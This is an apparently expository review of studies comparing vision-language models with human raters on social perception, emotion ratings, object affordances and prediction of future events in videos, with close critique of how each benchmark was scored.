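The film study by Santavirta and colleagues has a clearer human benchmark, because ten people rated each social feature of each frame and clip on a sliding scale. The researchers averaged GPT-4.1's ratings over five rounds. The table gives the average correlation across 136 of the features.

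| Comparison | Film frames | Film clips |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 with the average of ten people | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Five people with five others | 0.75 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 was closer to the human average than a typical individual was on 95% of the features for frames and 85% for clips. It did best on visible features, such as lying down (0.95), and worst on inferred ones, such as being compliant (0.41 for frames) or ignoring someone (0.27 for clips). People also agreed less about the inferred features. For clips, the model received only eight still frames and a transcript, which probably explains why it did badly on yelling and whispering.

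Santavirta and colleagues conclude that the model was about as reliable as five people on frames. This is slightly too generous, because they compared the model with the average of ten people but compared each group of five with the average of only five others, which is noisier. If two groups of five correlate at 0.75, five people would correlate at about 0.80 with the average of ten others. The equivalent figure for clips is about 0.85. The model's 0.74 is somewhat below both, but it is still a striking result for a system that cost about $100 to run, when the human ratings cost more than $10,000. The researchers add that the agreement does not indicate that the model perceives or understands the situations as people do.

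### Predicting feelings from networks that have none

Systems that can't answer questions can also predict how people feel about pictures. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) studied 180 image-recognition networks, none of them trained on emotion. Most had learned only to recognise objects or to tell pictures apart.

The main image set was OASIS, 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes that hundreds of people had rated for arousal, valence and beauty. The researchers fed each picture to a network and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons. To predict the average human rating of each picture from this activity, they fitted a linear formula to the other 899. They then correlated the predictions with the real ratings.

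The correlations across 72 object-recognition networks averaged 0.69 for arousal, 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for beauty. Because human averages contain noise, the team also calculated the share of the explainable variance that the predictions captured:

explained share = r² / r_split²

The share of explainable variance that the predictions captured is r² / r_split². Here r is the correlation between predictions and ratings, and r_split is the reliability of the average ratings, estimated by comparing two halves of the raters. For arousal, r was 0.688 and r_split was 0.963, so the share was 0.473 / 0.927, or about 51%. The best network trained only on images reached 73% across all the ratings.

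Training was essential, and no network with random, untrained connections did better than its trained counterpart. Among 24 networks with the same design and training pictures, each trained on a different task, such as detecting edges or estimating depth, the best predictors had learned to recognise objects and scenes. The information that predicts feelings therefore seems to concern what is in a picture more than its colours or outlines.

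Conwell and colleagues infer that perception contributes more to feeling than many psychological theories assume, since a system without a body or thoughts can predict most of the average response. The experiment shows that visual information is enough to make the prediction, but not that people's feelings arise the same way. If a network has learned to distinguish snakes from ropes, for example, the formula can learn from human ratings to give low valence to pictures that produce snake-like activity in the network. People's fear may still come from a racing heart, or from knowing that snakes bite, while the network only recognizes the snake. Conwell and colleagues reply in part that networks trained without category labels predicted feelings equally well, but they accept that such networks may learn categories on their own.

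These networks also do not judge emotion the way a VLM does. The formula was fitted to hundreds of human ratings, whereas the VLMs in the rating experiments were given none. Conwell and colleagues show that features learned for other purposes contain the relevant information, and the rating experiments show that a VLM can use such information without examples. The image-recognition networks have no emotions, yet their predictions for arousal and beauty were closer to the human average than the ratings of roughly three quarters of individual people.

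CLIP did best, accounting for 87% of the explainable variance. Its training on captions may have helped it organise pictures by what they mean to people. But it also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as most of the object-recognition networks, and some captions probably included emotional judgements, such as calling a sunset beautiful. The researchers therefore compared networks trained on the same 15 million pictures with and without captions. Training on captions alone gave an advantage of only about 4 percentage points in two of the three network sizes and none in the third. Combining both kinds of training worked better, by about 12 points in the largest networks.

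The predictions were much weaker for individuals. When the team fitted a separate formula to each person's ratings, the average correlation was 0.43 for beauty, 0.40 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. For beauty, individual correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.67, and the ratings of people with more typical tastes were easier to predict.

Unlike the VLMs, these networks had no special difficulty with arousal. Arousal was also predictable for pictures of places. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) presents 1,544 photographs of buildings and other built places, each with about 120 ratings from Japanese adults. A formula fitted to CLIP's features explained 81% of the variance in arousal and 87% in valence. The image features therefore seem to capture what makes a place arousing, at least for these pictures and raters.

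The VLMs' trouble with arousal probably arises later, when they have to rate the picture on a scale whose meaning they must guess. A formula fitted to people's ratings already reflects how that particular group used the word "arousal". Giving a VLM a few dozen rated pictures as examples would test this explanation. If its arousal ratings then improved much more than its valence ratings, the main difficulty would be the meaning of the scale.

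## Affordance tests with agreed answers

Many questions about affordances, such as whether an adult could sit in a doll's chair, have answers that nearly everyone accepts, so researchers can mark a model's answer right or wrong. They can't do this with ratings of how arousing a picture is, because a viewer who disagrees with everyone else hasn't made a mistake. Models do worse than people on most affordance tests of this kind, but how much worse depends heavily on how the researchers wrote and scored the questions.

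### How a question gets an agreed answer

One way to find agreed answers is to ask many people the same question. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* describes a task in which volunteers in China saw pictures of nine objects at a time and answered questions like "Which objects are sit-able?" The researchers collected answers from 528 people about 14 actions, which gave the percentage of people who accepted each pairing of an object and an action. If 88% of people say that one can grasp a hammer, a test can count that answer as correct. A careful test would leave out pairings that only half of them accept, because these have no agreed answer.

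Experts can also write the questions and check one another's answers, which requires fewer people. For routes through a room, people can draw the answer. In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, volunteers used a mouse to trace the path they would take through each of 50 indoor scenes, and the researchers combined the traces into a map of where people would walk. Tests with a robot don't need human judgements, because researchers can observe whether it gets through a gap or hits the wall.

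None of these methods gives credit to a model that says someone can walk through a glass wall, however natural its sentence sounds, whereas a score based on embedding distance might.

### A4Bench

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures, in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) Sixty annotators wrote the questions, and at least five others reviewed each one. Most concern fixed properties of objects, such as shape and material. The other 718 (calculated from the published percentages) concern affordances that depend on close inspection, time, culture or the person.

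| Kind of question | Number | Example | Best model | People, worst to best | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed properties | 1,282 | What a compass is for | 14.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 82–86% | 1.8% |
| Misleading | 187 | A pillow that looks like a fire hydrant | 69.5% (DeepSeek-VL2) | 84–87% | 44.9% |
| Time-dependent | 210 | Concrete that one can walk on only after it has cured | 13.3% (ChatGPT-4o) | 81–84% | 1.4% |
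| Cultural | 118 | A thumbs-up that signals approval in one country and hails a taxi in another | 24.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 79–85% | 0.9% |
| Individual | 203 | A stroller that seats an infant but not an adult | 12.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 76–82% | 0.05% |
| All | 2,000 | | 18.1% (Gemini 2.0 Pro) | 81–85% | 5.6% |

The paper's sample question evidently goes with a picture of a magnetic compass, though the text refers only to "this object". The model must choose the true statements from five: the object can determine direction, measure precise time, help with navigation in the wilderness, draw accurate circles, or operate by the Earth's magnetic field. The first, third and fifth are presumably correct. The question gives no indication of how many to choose.

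Exact-match scoring counts an answer only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one. Someone who picked two of the three true statements about the compass would score zero, as would someone who picked only the one about circles. This turns moderate differences in accuracy per option into large differences in score. A person who judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get 59% of the questions right (0.9⁵), while a person who is right 70% of the time per option would get 17%.

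Wang and colleagues also report error rates on single options. The best person judged about 93% of the options correctly and Gemini 2.0 Pro about 60%, a gap of 33 points, compared with 67 under exact matching. But random guessing gets about 52% of the options right. Gemini 2.0 Pro was therefore close to guessing by either measure, covering about 21% of the distance between guessing and the best person on single options and 16% under exact matching.

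The way the team ran the test is a bigger reason for doubt. Gemini 2.0 Pro chose only 39% of the correct options on average, fewer than the 58% that a random guesser would choose. A model that assumed each question had one right answer would produce this pattern. The human participants saw representative examples beforehand, which probably showed them that several options could be correct, but the models saw none. The models also did far better on misleading objects, where the high score for guessing suggests that most questions had a yes-or-no answer. The format can't explain the whole gap, though, because nearly a third of the options Gemini 2.0 Pro chose were wrong.

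The annotators also rewrote questions until a model got them wrong, and the paper describes no such filter for people. The test therefore has unusually many questions that are hard for models, so 18% does not estimate how often a model would be right about affordances in ordinary life. The filter may also explain why the scores vary so little. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 16%, and mPLUG-Owl3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 13%.

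The newest dated versions in the comparison are from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published A4Bench scores for later models.

### Simpler questions for a newer model

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, did much better on simpler questions. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) tested it on eight properties of objects in pictures, and it was right 81% of the time. It scored 95% on whether things could roll and 92% on whether they could open, but 72% on whether they could be lifted and 62% on whether they were movable. Prompting it to reason first lowered the average to 78%. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 39 pictures per property, in which case one picture would change a score by 2.6 points. The difference between 95% and 62% is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be.

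"Movable" was the hardest property, perhaps because its meaning is unclear. Someone strong enough can move almost anything, so the right answer depends on who is pushing and on what the labellers had in mind. The labels do seem to follow a consistent rule, since a system that the researchers trained on their own labels reached 95% on this property. GPT-5.4's errors may therefore come more from not knowing that rule than from not knowing what can be moved.

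### Robots and bodies of other sizes

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested whether models could judge affordances for a body unlike a person's. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 descriptions of six versions of a small cylindrical robot, each with one skill (scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting). The models saw frames from real robots' cameras and from AI-generated videos, and some pictures of single objects, and listed the things the robot could use its skill on. The researchers compared these lists with human labels for 774 appearances of 100 objects. As a baseline, they described a humanoid robot with human abilities and scored the models on pushing, picking and lifting.

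For the humanoid robot, Claude had an F1 score of 0.53 out of 1, GPT-5 had 0.51 and Gemini had 0.36. Gemini did best for the other robots, with 0.50. The models rarely listed an object that a robot couldn't handle, but missed many that it could. They did better with food and sports equipment than with construction materials, which the researchers attribute to training data full of people eating and playing.

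The models were less cautious about lifting and cutting. The lifting robot is half a metre tall and has to get underneath whatever it lifts, yet Claude and GPT-5 listed objects lying on the ground as liftable. The cutting robot can cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models also listed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot as cuttable. Golf balls have plastic covers, so at least one of these labels is debatable.

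Some of the misses reflect the scoring more than the models. For the humanoid robot, the models often suggested throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy. Both are real affordances, but they weren't among the three on the researchers' list, so they didn't count. The labels were the only human reference, and the team did not measure how well one person's list would match another's. Jones and colleagues suggest that in future people check each model answer instead of comparing it with a fixed list.

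People scale their judgements to their own bodies. Experiments from the 1980s found that people judge whether they can walk through a gap by comparing its width with their shoulders, and whether they can climb a step by their leg length. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* cites these experiments and reports a newer one, in which the actions that objects allowed changed abruptly near the size of a human body. Smaller objects mostly allowed grasping or throwing, and larger ones mostly allowed sitting or standing. When 100 other volunteers imagined being the size of a cat or an elephant, the boundary moved down for the cat. It seemed to move up for the elephant, but that shift was not statistically significant.

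The team then gave the names of the objects to language models that had learned mainly from text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a boundary in the same place as people's, but smaller. The older and much smaller models BERT and GPT-2 showed none. Text alone therefore seems to carry some information about the size of the human body, though GPT-4's result was only just significant (p = 0.046) and the journal's assessment called the evidence incomplete. The paper reports the effect of imagining another body only for people, so it doesn't show whether a model could make the same adjustment.

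None of these experiments tests whether a VLM can judge from a photograph of a gap if a particular person would fit. The closest 2026 test concerns robots. *PASS-VLN* (2026) compares a navigation system that takes the robot's width into account with one trained as if the robot were 10 centimetres wide. Even when the researchers told the second system whether each route was passable, it collided more as the robot got wider, because fitting through a gap also requires lining up with it and keeping clear of the sides.

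General-purpose models have trouble with this kind of control too. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had VLMs choose each movement of a simulated human body while separate software handled balance and motor control. The models lost track of where the body was, whether it had reached its goal and whether it had hit something. A model that answers a question about a gap correctly could still walk the body into the door frame.

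### Choosing what to do

*VisualActBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out what someone should do, rather than just what they could do, in 1,074 short videos of traffic, homes, security incidents and people using machines. The models were not asked a question about the scene. For example, a model shown a cluttered room should suggest tidying it. Human annotators had written 3,733 suitable actions, rated the priority of each from 0 to 4, and marked it as proactive or reactive.

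The team paired each model's suggestions with the human ones by embedding similarity, and counted a pair as a match if the cosine was above a threshold such as 0.5. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the 29 models in the main comparison, at 36.7 out of 100. In a separate experiment, further training on preferences raised an InternVL model's F1 from 33.7 to 40.7, above GPT-4o's. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

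Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fall well short of people, but they report no human score. A second group of annotators would probably choose other actions or other words and score well below 100, so the size of the gap is unclear.

### Unusual uses of objects

Tests with agreed answers are older than VLMs. In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios about unusual uses of objects to test whether patterns in text could account for human knowledge of affordances. In one, Erik needs to dry his feet after wading in a lake, and he uses his shirt, his glasses or his towel, depending on the version. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that the shirt and the glasses were equally unrelated to the rest of the story, according to a language model of the time. People still rated using the shirt as much more sensible than using the glasses.

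Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the experiment with three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a word to which the model assigns probability *p*, so less probable words have higher surprisal. Only GPT-3 had significantly higher surprisal for the impossible object than for the possible one.

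The team also asked 123 students to rate how sensible each scenario was. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in the ratings for possible and impossible objects, while whether the object would work explained 34%. The researchers concluded that people use something beyond the statistics of language, but did not claim to have shown that it was bodily experience. They expected more powerful models to narrow the gap.

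Surprisal is an indirect measure because it reflects how likely a writer is to mention a shirt at that point in a story. Few writers would, even though a shirt can dry feet. Later models can answer the question directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the human boundary between small and large objects, which the smaller and older BERT didn't, so language models seem to have improved.

Models still do badly when a task requires several steps. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) presents a text game in which players ask up to 20 questions about physical properties to identify a target affordance. An optimal strategy needs 2.5 questions on average. All the models scored roughly 20 to 50 percentage points below people, and most open models solved only 15% to 27% of the games, about as many as a player using a fixed list of questions (25%). Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 4.6 points.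 A model can lose this game by asking poor questions even if it can judge each affordance correctly, so a low score doesn't show that it would make an error such as choosing glasses to dry Erik's feet.

### Ways of moving through a scene

Researchers can compare people's judgements with a model's internal activity as well as with its written answers. Bartnik and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, asked people which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming and climbing, were possible in photographs of indoor and outdoor places. They also recorded people's brain activity with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow, and measured the activity of artificial neural networks processing the same photographs. As Silson did with drawn routes, they worked out which photographs were similar on each measure, then checked how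 closely these patterns of similarity matched.

People's judgements sorted the places into distinct groups along at least three dimensions, rather than on a single scale from easy to hard to cross. Activity in scene-responsive visual cortex also reflected the possible movements, whatever participants were doing in the scanner. Objects, surface materials and the kind of place did not account for this. By contrast, *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* (2018) reported that scene functions shaped how people categorised places but were not distinctly represented in the same brain regions. The results may differ because the 2018 experiment covered what one can do in a place in general, whereas the 2025 one covered only ways of moving.

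The networks captured the possible movements less well than the objects in the pictures. Training them on people's affordance judgements, or using embeddings of text about affordances, brought them closer to people, but no network fully matched the human pattern. Language seems to help. An earlier abstract, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues, 2024), reported that CLIP made better predictions than networks trained to recognise scenes or objects. Republikein's *Affordances in the brain* reports that GPT-4 also did worse than people at predicting the possible actions. The 2025 study tested no later VLM of that kind, as far as its abstract and the news coverage show.

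### Agreement and conflict with free descriptions

The networks' weakness on locomotion is the closest parallel to the affordance gap in free descriptions, because both experiments compared affordances with something else. A4Bench contains only affordance questions, so its low scores can't show that affordances are harder for models than naming objects or predicting events. The locomotion study found a difference between affordances and objects without using any text written by the models, so the difference couldn't have come from long answers or from the way embeddings represent them.

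The results differ most in the size of the gap between models and people. Models' descriptions of affordances were only somewhat further from the human average than a typical person's, whereas most models did barely better than guessing on A4Bench. The A4Bench annotators chose questions to make a model fail, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not choose their photographs that way. GPT-5.4's 81% on simple properties is more consistent with the description results than with the A4Bench results.

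The results on prompting also seem to conflict. Better prompts made no detectable difference to affordance descriptions, but in the robot experiment a short task description raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.1 on the real-world videos. The task description may have helped mainly by steering the models towards the actions on the researchers' list. Free description has no such list, so a prompt can't help in that way.

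Conventional answers can also raise one kind of score and lower the other. A model that suggests the sofa to everyone who needs a rest will usually be close to the average human description, but it loses points when the sofa is wet, the person is too short to climb onto it, or the agent is a robot that can only push.

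## Tests of predicting what happens next

Suppose a customer in a second-hand shop reaches for a box of records sticking out over the edge of a shelf. A viewer could predict how the shop will change in the next five minutes, whether the box will fall, and whether the customer will catch it. Rosenberg and colleagues tested predictions about places by asking open-ended questions about photographs, and the models' answers were close to people's. Other researchers have tested predictions about objects and people, usually by stopping a video before the outcome and comparing each answer with what happened next. Models do much worse than people on most of these tests.

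A test that scores predictions against what happened next in a video doesn't measure agreement with people, unless its makers keep only the questions on which most people predicted the outcome correctly. Several outcomes may be plausible when the video is stopped, but the recording shows only one. If most people expect a box to fall off a shelf and it stays there, a model that predicts a fall is marked wrong even though it agrees with them.

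### How far people agree about the future

In *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) tested how often people foresee the recorded outcome of an event. They filmed a ball, a cube and a spinning top falling onto a surface. Fifteen participants looked at 20 still frames, 11 from the moment of release and nine from the moment of impact, each with a short description of the event. They wrote what would happen next and drew the path the object would take.

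On average, 61% of participants correctly named the first consequence in the recording after a release, and 47% did after an impact. These figures understate the agreement, because the researchers counted only the first event each person mentioned. They counted "It falls and bounces" as a fall and "it bounces" as a rebound, although both participants may have expected the same sequence.

Some of the disagreement was real, however. In one recording, a red cube stayed still after it landed, as 27% of participants had expected. Two video generators each made the cube do something else that 40% had expected, so their wrong predictions were more humanlike than the correct one.

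Two people's drawn paths also differed from each other, typically by 0.86 times the object's size after a release and 1.79 times after an impact. A person's path was typically slightly closer to the recorded one, differing by 0.75 and 1.53 times the object's size, as expected if people's guesses were scattered around the true path.

The six models in this experiment generate video instead of answering questions, so their results are not direct evidence about VLMs. The human results still help in judging other tests. If the researchers had marked each written answer right or wrong against the recording, the average participant would have scored about 55%, even though they only had to say what a dropped object would do.

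### EscherVerse

In a much larger test, *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 8,000 questions about real online videos, a collection they call EscherVerse. The team released the first version in January 2026 and has since added analyses, but apart from the team's own models, the newest in the main comparison are from 2025.

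The team filtered 3.8 million videos by their captions and kept 11,328 clips with plenty of movement and interaction. They instructed a VLM to write questions that depended on the video, with wrong options that reflected typical mistakes such as confusing left and right. Other models and human annotators then checked the questions.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly. Eleven people averaged 91%, with individual scores from 85% to 95%. On true-or-false questions, where guessing would score about 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61% and GPT-5 56%. The table gives scores by category for the two strongest models and the strongest open one.

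| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in an object's shape or state | 73% | 68% | 60% |
| People's actions and intentions | 70% | 65% | 59% |
| Changing positions of objects | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| Objects that go out of view | 56% | 52% | 49% |
| Different viewpoints | 54% | 51% | 46% |
| Predictions and hypothetical events | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| All questions | 57% | 53% | 50% |

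Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both scored lowest on predictions, though only by a fraction of a point. The category also includes hypothetical questions about events that never took place, so it doesn't test forecasting alone. People may also have found the predictions harder than the other questions. Gu and colleagues don't report human scores by category, and nobody else can calculate them because the public data omit individual human answers.

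A small comparison of questions about the same video was inconclusive. Of its 50 pairs, 16 matched a prediction question with one about tracking an object. Three models' scores differed by 4 to 8 points between the two sides of the pairs, but the confidence intervals all included zero. With so few pairs, the comparison might not have detected even a fairly large difference.

The 11 people had helped to build the benchmark and had learned the question formats and common mistakes. Each answered all 8,000 questions before seeing any labels or other people's answers. To score a person, the team compared their answers with a reference that left out that person's own answers, and a senior reviewer settled any remaining disagreement. The 91% figure therefore shows how often trained annotators agreed with colleagues who had the same training. Untrained viewers would probably score lower, though training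 is unlikely to account for the whole 33-point gap.

#### What the models got wrong

To check whether models failed questions because they did not recognise something in the video, Gu and colleagues paired 200 of the questions with simpler ones about a detail needed for the answer. The models received the same 16 still frames for both. Six of the seven models got 70% to 86% of the simple questions right, 32 to 50 percentage points better than on the main questions. The exception was Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model, which scored about 40% on both. For most models, then, failing to recognise the necessary detail explains only a minority of the errors.

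The team also had two people classify 100 errors from each of three models without knowing which model had made each one. The two agreed on 79% of the errors, and a third person decided the rest. The most common problem, at 29%, was losing track of where or when something happened. Another 24% came from confusing viewpoints. For example, when asked which way a surfer was facing, models answered with the wave instead of the shore. Wrong physical predictions made up 14% and recognition errors 12%.

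Another 10% of the errors came from ambiguous questions. If the share is the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ambiguity lowered its score by about 4 points, which is small compared with the gap between its score and people's.

These results suggest that models often fail before they predict anything. To say where a golf ball will stop, a model must first identify where it is, which way it is moving and whose left or right the question means. But the classification gives each error only one main cause, and it describes the answer instead of what happened inside the model. A model that gets the position wrong might still have predicted poorly if it had got the position right.

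Gu and colleagues also trained open models on 35,963 similar questions. Training raised the overall score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 46.3% to 49.9% and its score on predictions from 44.8% to 48.3%. The 3.5-point gain on predictions closed only about 8% of the gap between the model and the human average, though Gu and colleagues call the gains substantial. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, training on questions about movement or intentions helped most with questions of the same kind, which suggests that part of the benefit was specific to the content of the training questions.

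### What an object will do

Infants look longer at events that surprise them, and psychologists use this to study what infants expect objects to do. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI systems. In one simulated scene, a ball rolls towards a brick and either changes course or passes through it. The system must judge whether the event is possible. This requires an expectation about what the ball should do, though not a forecast.

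Three people rated each video after watching ten examples in which everything behaved normally. Their majority vote was right 96% of the time on the main set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the VLMs, scored 56% and guessing would give 50%. A majority vote is more reliable than one person's rating, and if the raters' mistakes were independent, individuals who were right 89% of the time would reach 96% by majority vote. The models also had an advantage, because the team reported each model's best result from about a dozen runs with different settings.

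A score near 50% can come from random guessing or from giving the same answer every time. *PhysMRV* (2026) found that two newer open models called nearly every event plausible on another physics test, GRASP. Qwen3-VL was right about 95% of the plausible events and 2% of the implausible ones, and InternVL3.5-8B about 98% and 1%. With a method for retrieving and checking physical knowledge, the models rejected implausible events far more often but also rejected many plausible ones. Their average accuracy rose only to 58% and 57%.

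People are also poor at some physical judgements. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues asked people and models whether wooden block towers in 100 photographs were stable. People were right 66% of the time. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than chance, although only GPT-4V's result was statistically significant. GPT-4V's answers explained 7% of the variance in people's judgements, compared with 35% for the human average.

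Those models are now old, but later work suggests that VLMs struggle partly because they fail to use information they already have. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) reports that researchers could read a tower's stability from the internal activity of VLMs with high accuracy. They also trained the models with two methods, one of which let the models interact with their environment, but neither made them answer reliably on new tasks.

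A system that is right as often as people may still make different predictions. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Physion, a set of simulated videos that stop before the outcome, so that viewers have to predict whether two objects will touch. They trained a classifier on the output of V-JEPA 2, a network that processes video, and it was right 73.2% of the time on 1,200 new videos. People were right 74.2% of the time.

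The researchers split the roughly 100 people who had judged each video into two halves, and the halves' majority answers differed on 4.8% of the videos. The classifier's answer differed from the human majority's on 26.4%. People were right only about three quarters of the time but agreed closely with one another, so they must often have made the same wrong prediction.

V-JEPA 2's classifier scored 12 points higher than people on videos of objects linking together and about 10 points lower on falling dominoes. Outperforming people makes its answers less humanlike. But if the classifier and people had made their mistakes independently, they would have disagreed on well over 30% of the videos, so some of the same videos were hard for both. V-JEPA 2 is not a VLM, and its classifier learned from about 8,000 labelled examples.

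VLMs without such training do badly on Physion++, a harder version of the task in which the outcome depends on a hidden property such as friction. *PhysMind* (2026) uses matched pairs of videos in which the objects start in the same position but have different hidden properties and outcomes. A model gets credit only if it predicts both outcomes correctly. The differences reported in the paper imply that GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of the pairs right, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. A system designed for the task got only 27.1%.

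### What a person will do

The clearest evidence that forecasting is harder for models than description comes from *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025), which tested both with multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of activities such as basketball, climbing and cooking. Anticipation questions asked, for example, which way a person would move next, while descriptive questions asked about events in the clip.

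| | Describing the clip | Anticipating what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 37% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, scored 15 points below people on description and 38 points below them on anticipation. The team wrote two versions of each question, with the wrong options reworded, and a model had to get both right. None of the 273 human participants saw both versions, and the human scores appear to count one version at a time. On the hardest questions, which 37% to 70% of people answered correctly, the human score was about 60%. It would have been below 50% if the team had required two correct answers from different people. Models scored 10% to 12% lower under the stricter rule, so the difference in scoring explains only part of the gap.

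Foss and colleagues also raised the human score by removing the 14% of questions on which the most common human answer differed from the official one. This was a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it also removed any question whose outcome surprised most people. GPT-4o and Gemini were at a further disadvantage because they received only ten still frames from each clip, and Gemini's extended reasoning was off.

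*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a more difficult test with open-ended answers. It divided 32 first-person videos into 3,014 short steps and ended each one just before its result became visible. The models had to describe what the person was trying to do, why, and what they would do next. A language model then rated from 0 to 100 how closely each answer matched a human-written reference.

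Of the three questions, all 15 models did worst on the one about the next action. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo had the highest score on it, 44, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 33. On a sample of 320 steps, three people averaged 70.7 across the three questions, 16.9 points more than the best model. They thought several next actions were reasonable in 33% of cases.

Poor foresight explains just part of the low scores for the next action. When four models also saw the next step itself, their average score for naming it rose only from 39 to 52. Most of the lost points must therefore have other causes, such as choosing a different level of detail from the reference or failing to recognise the action.

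People do not always do well at this kind of task. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on anticipating whether someone would interact with a robot. People's judgements correlated at an average of only 0.42 when they saw a moving skeleton and 0.26 when they could see the person's appearance. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the best VLM without special training, reached an F1 of 0.57 from a single picture, the same as the human average from the skeleton alone. Several larger models did worse when they also received video, which would normally be expected to help.

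### Why forecasts of a scene look more human

More than half of the models' scores on the open-ended future tasks were below 0. Forecasts on these tasks score well when they are close to what people usually write, so "some customers will have left and others will have arrived" would be an excellent forecast for almost any shop five minutes later. It would get no credit on a test scored against the recorded outcome if the same customers were still there.

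Pan and colleagues scored the same predictions in two ways. Qwen3-VL-32B got 30 out of 100 for matching the next action in the video, but 73 when another model judged only whether the person could carry out the predicted action at that point. The two scores come from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, but all 15 models scored higher on the second measure.

The time span also matters. How a customer is moving now has little effect on how a shop will look in five minutes, so knowing what usually happens in shops is enough for a good answer. VLMs are good at naming kinds of places, and their training data contain many descriptions of what goes on there. The tests with recorded outcomes mostly concern the next few seconds, when what happens depends on how particular people and objects are moving.

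Some test makers remove questions that a model can answer from general knowledge. Foss and colleagues discarded about 39% of theirs because a text-only model had answered both versions correctly without the video. This makes the test a better measure of visual understanding, but it also removes many of the forecasts on which VLMs would seem most humanlike.

The remaining questions often require models to follow movement over time, which they seem to do poorly. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, three of four models did better with only the last frame than with the whole clip in order, and only one benefited significantly from seeing the frames in the right order. The errors about position, time and viewpoint in EscherVerse are consistent with this weakness. *CausalSpatial* (2026) suggests a related cause, that models reason in words that do not stay consistent with the scene's three-dimensional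 layout.

A preference for the usual outcome may also bring a model's forecasts closer to people's, because people mostly forecast ordinary changes. On the other kind of test, the same preference would lead a model to accept a ball that passes through a brick, or to miss the hidden friction that stops an object from sliding. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026), which tests anticipation among other skills, reports that VLMs often give plausible but incorrect answers.

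Scoring and the choice of questions can't explain the whole difference, because people beat the best model on Pan and colleagues' open questions, where both saw the same videos and were marked the same way. To measure how much these two factors explain, researchers could ask people and models what will happen next in the same clips, then score each answer both by its distance from the human average and by its match with the recording. They would need to test forecasts of a few seconds and of five minutes, since none of the tests above with recorded outcomes covers the longer span.

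## Tests of six explanations for the affordance gap

A model may correctly identify a church and sensibly predict what will happen there in the next five minutes, yet describe where to sit in a way that people wouldn't. In their second experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues tested six explanations for this gap. They started with technical problems that bigger or better-equipped models might not have, and ended with problems that would require a different kind of training to fix.

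| Explanation | Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts leave too little room for the answer | Affordance prompts are longer than others | No reliable difference |
| Models are less certain about affordances | Affordance answers contain more hedging | No reliable difference |
| Models give stock answers | More affordance scores fall below 0 | About as few as on general knowledge |
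| The image encoder supplies too little spatial information | Models improve when a text replaces the picture | No change on walking, worse on sitting |
| Models don't place themselves in the scene | Models improve when told where the viewer stands | A very small improvement |
| Captions rarely tell anyone what they could do | Captions contain less of this language than how-to articles | Slightly fewer affordance words, and hardly any "you" |

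The team first checked whether the models wrote about affordances in an unusual style. The models' affordance descriptions did not differ reliably from their other descriptions in length, variety of vocabulary, similarity of the words to one another or sentiment. Only three of the 15 tasks concern affordances, so this comparison could easily miss a real difference, as could the tests of prompt length and hedging.

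### Prompt length, hedging and stock answers

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and some of the DeepSeek models had very low limits. If long prompts caused the affordance gap by reaching these limits, the affordance prompts should have been the longest. Average length ranged from 924 characters for affect to 1,124 for future tasks, and the affordance prompts were not unusually long.

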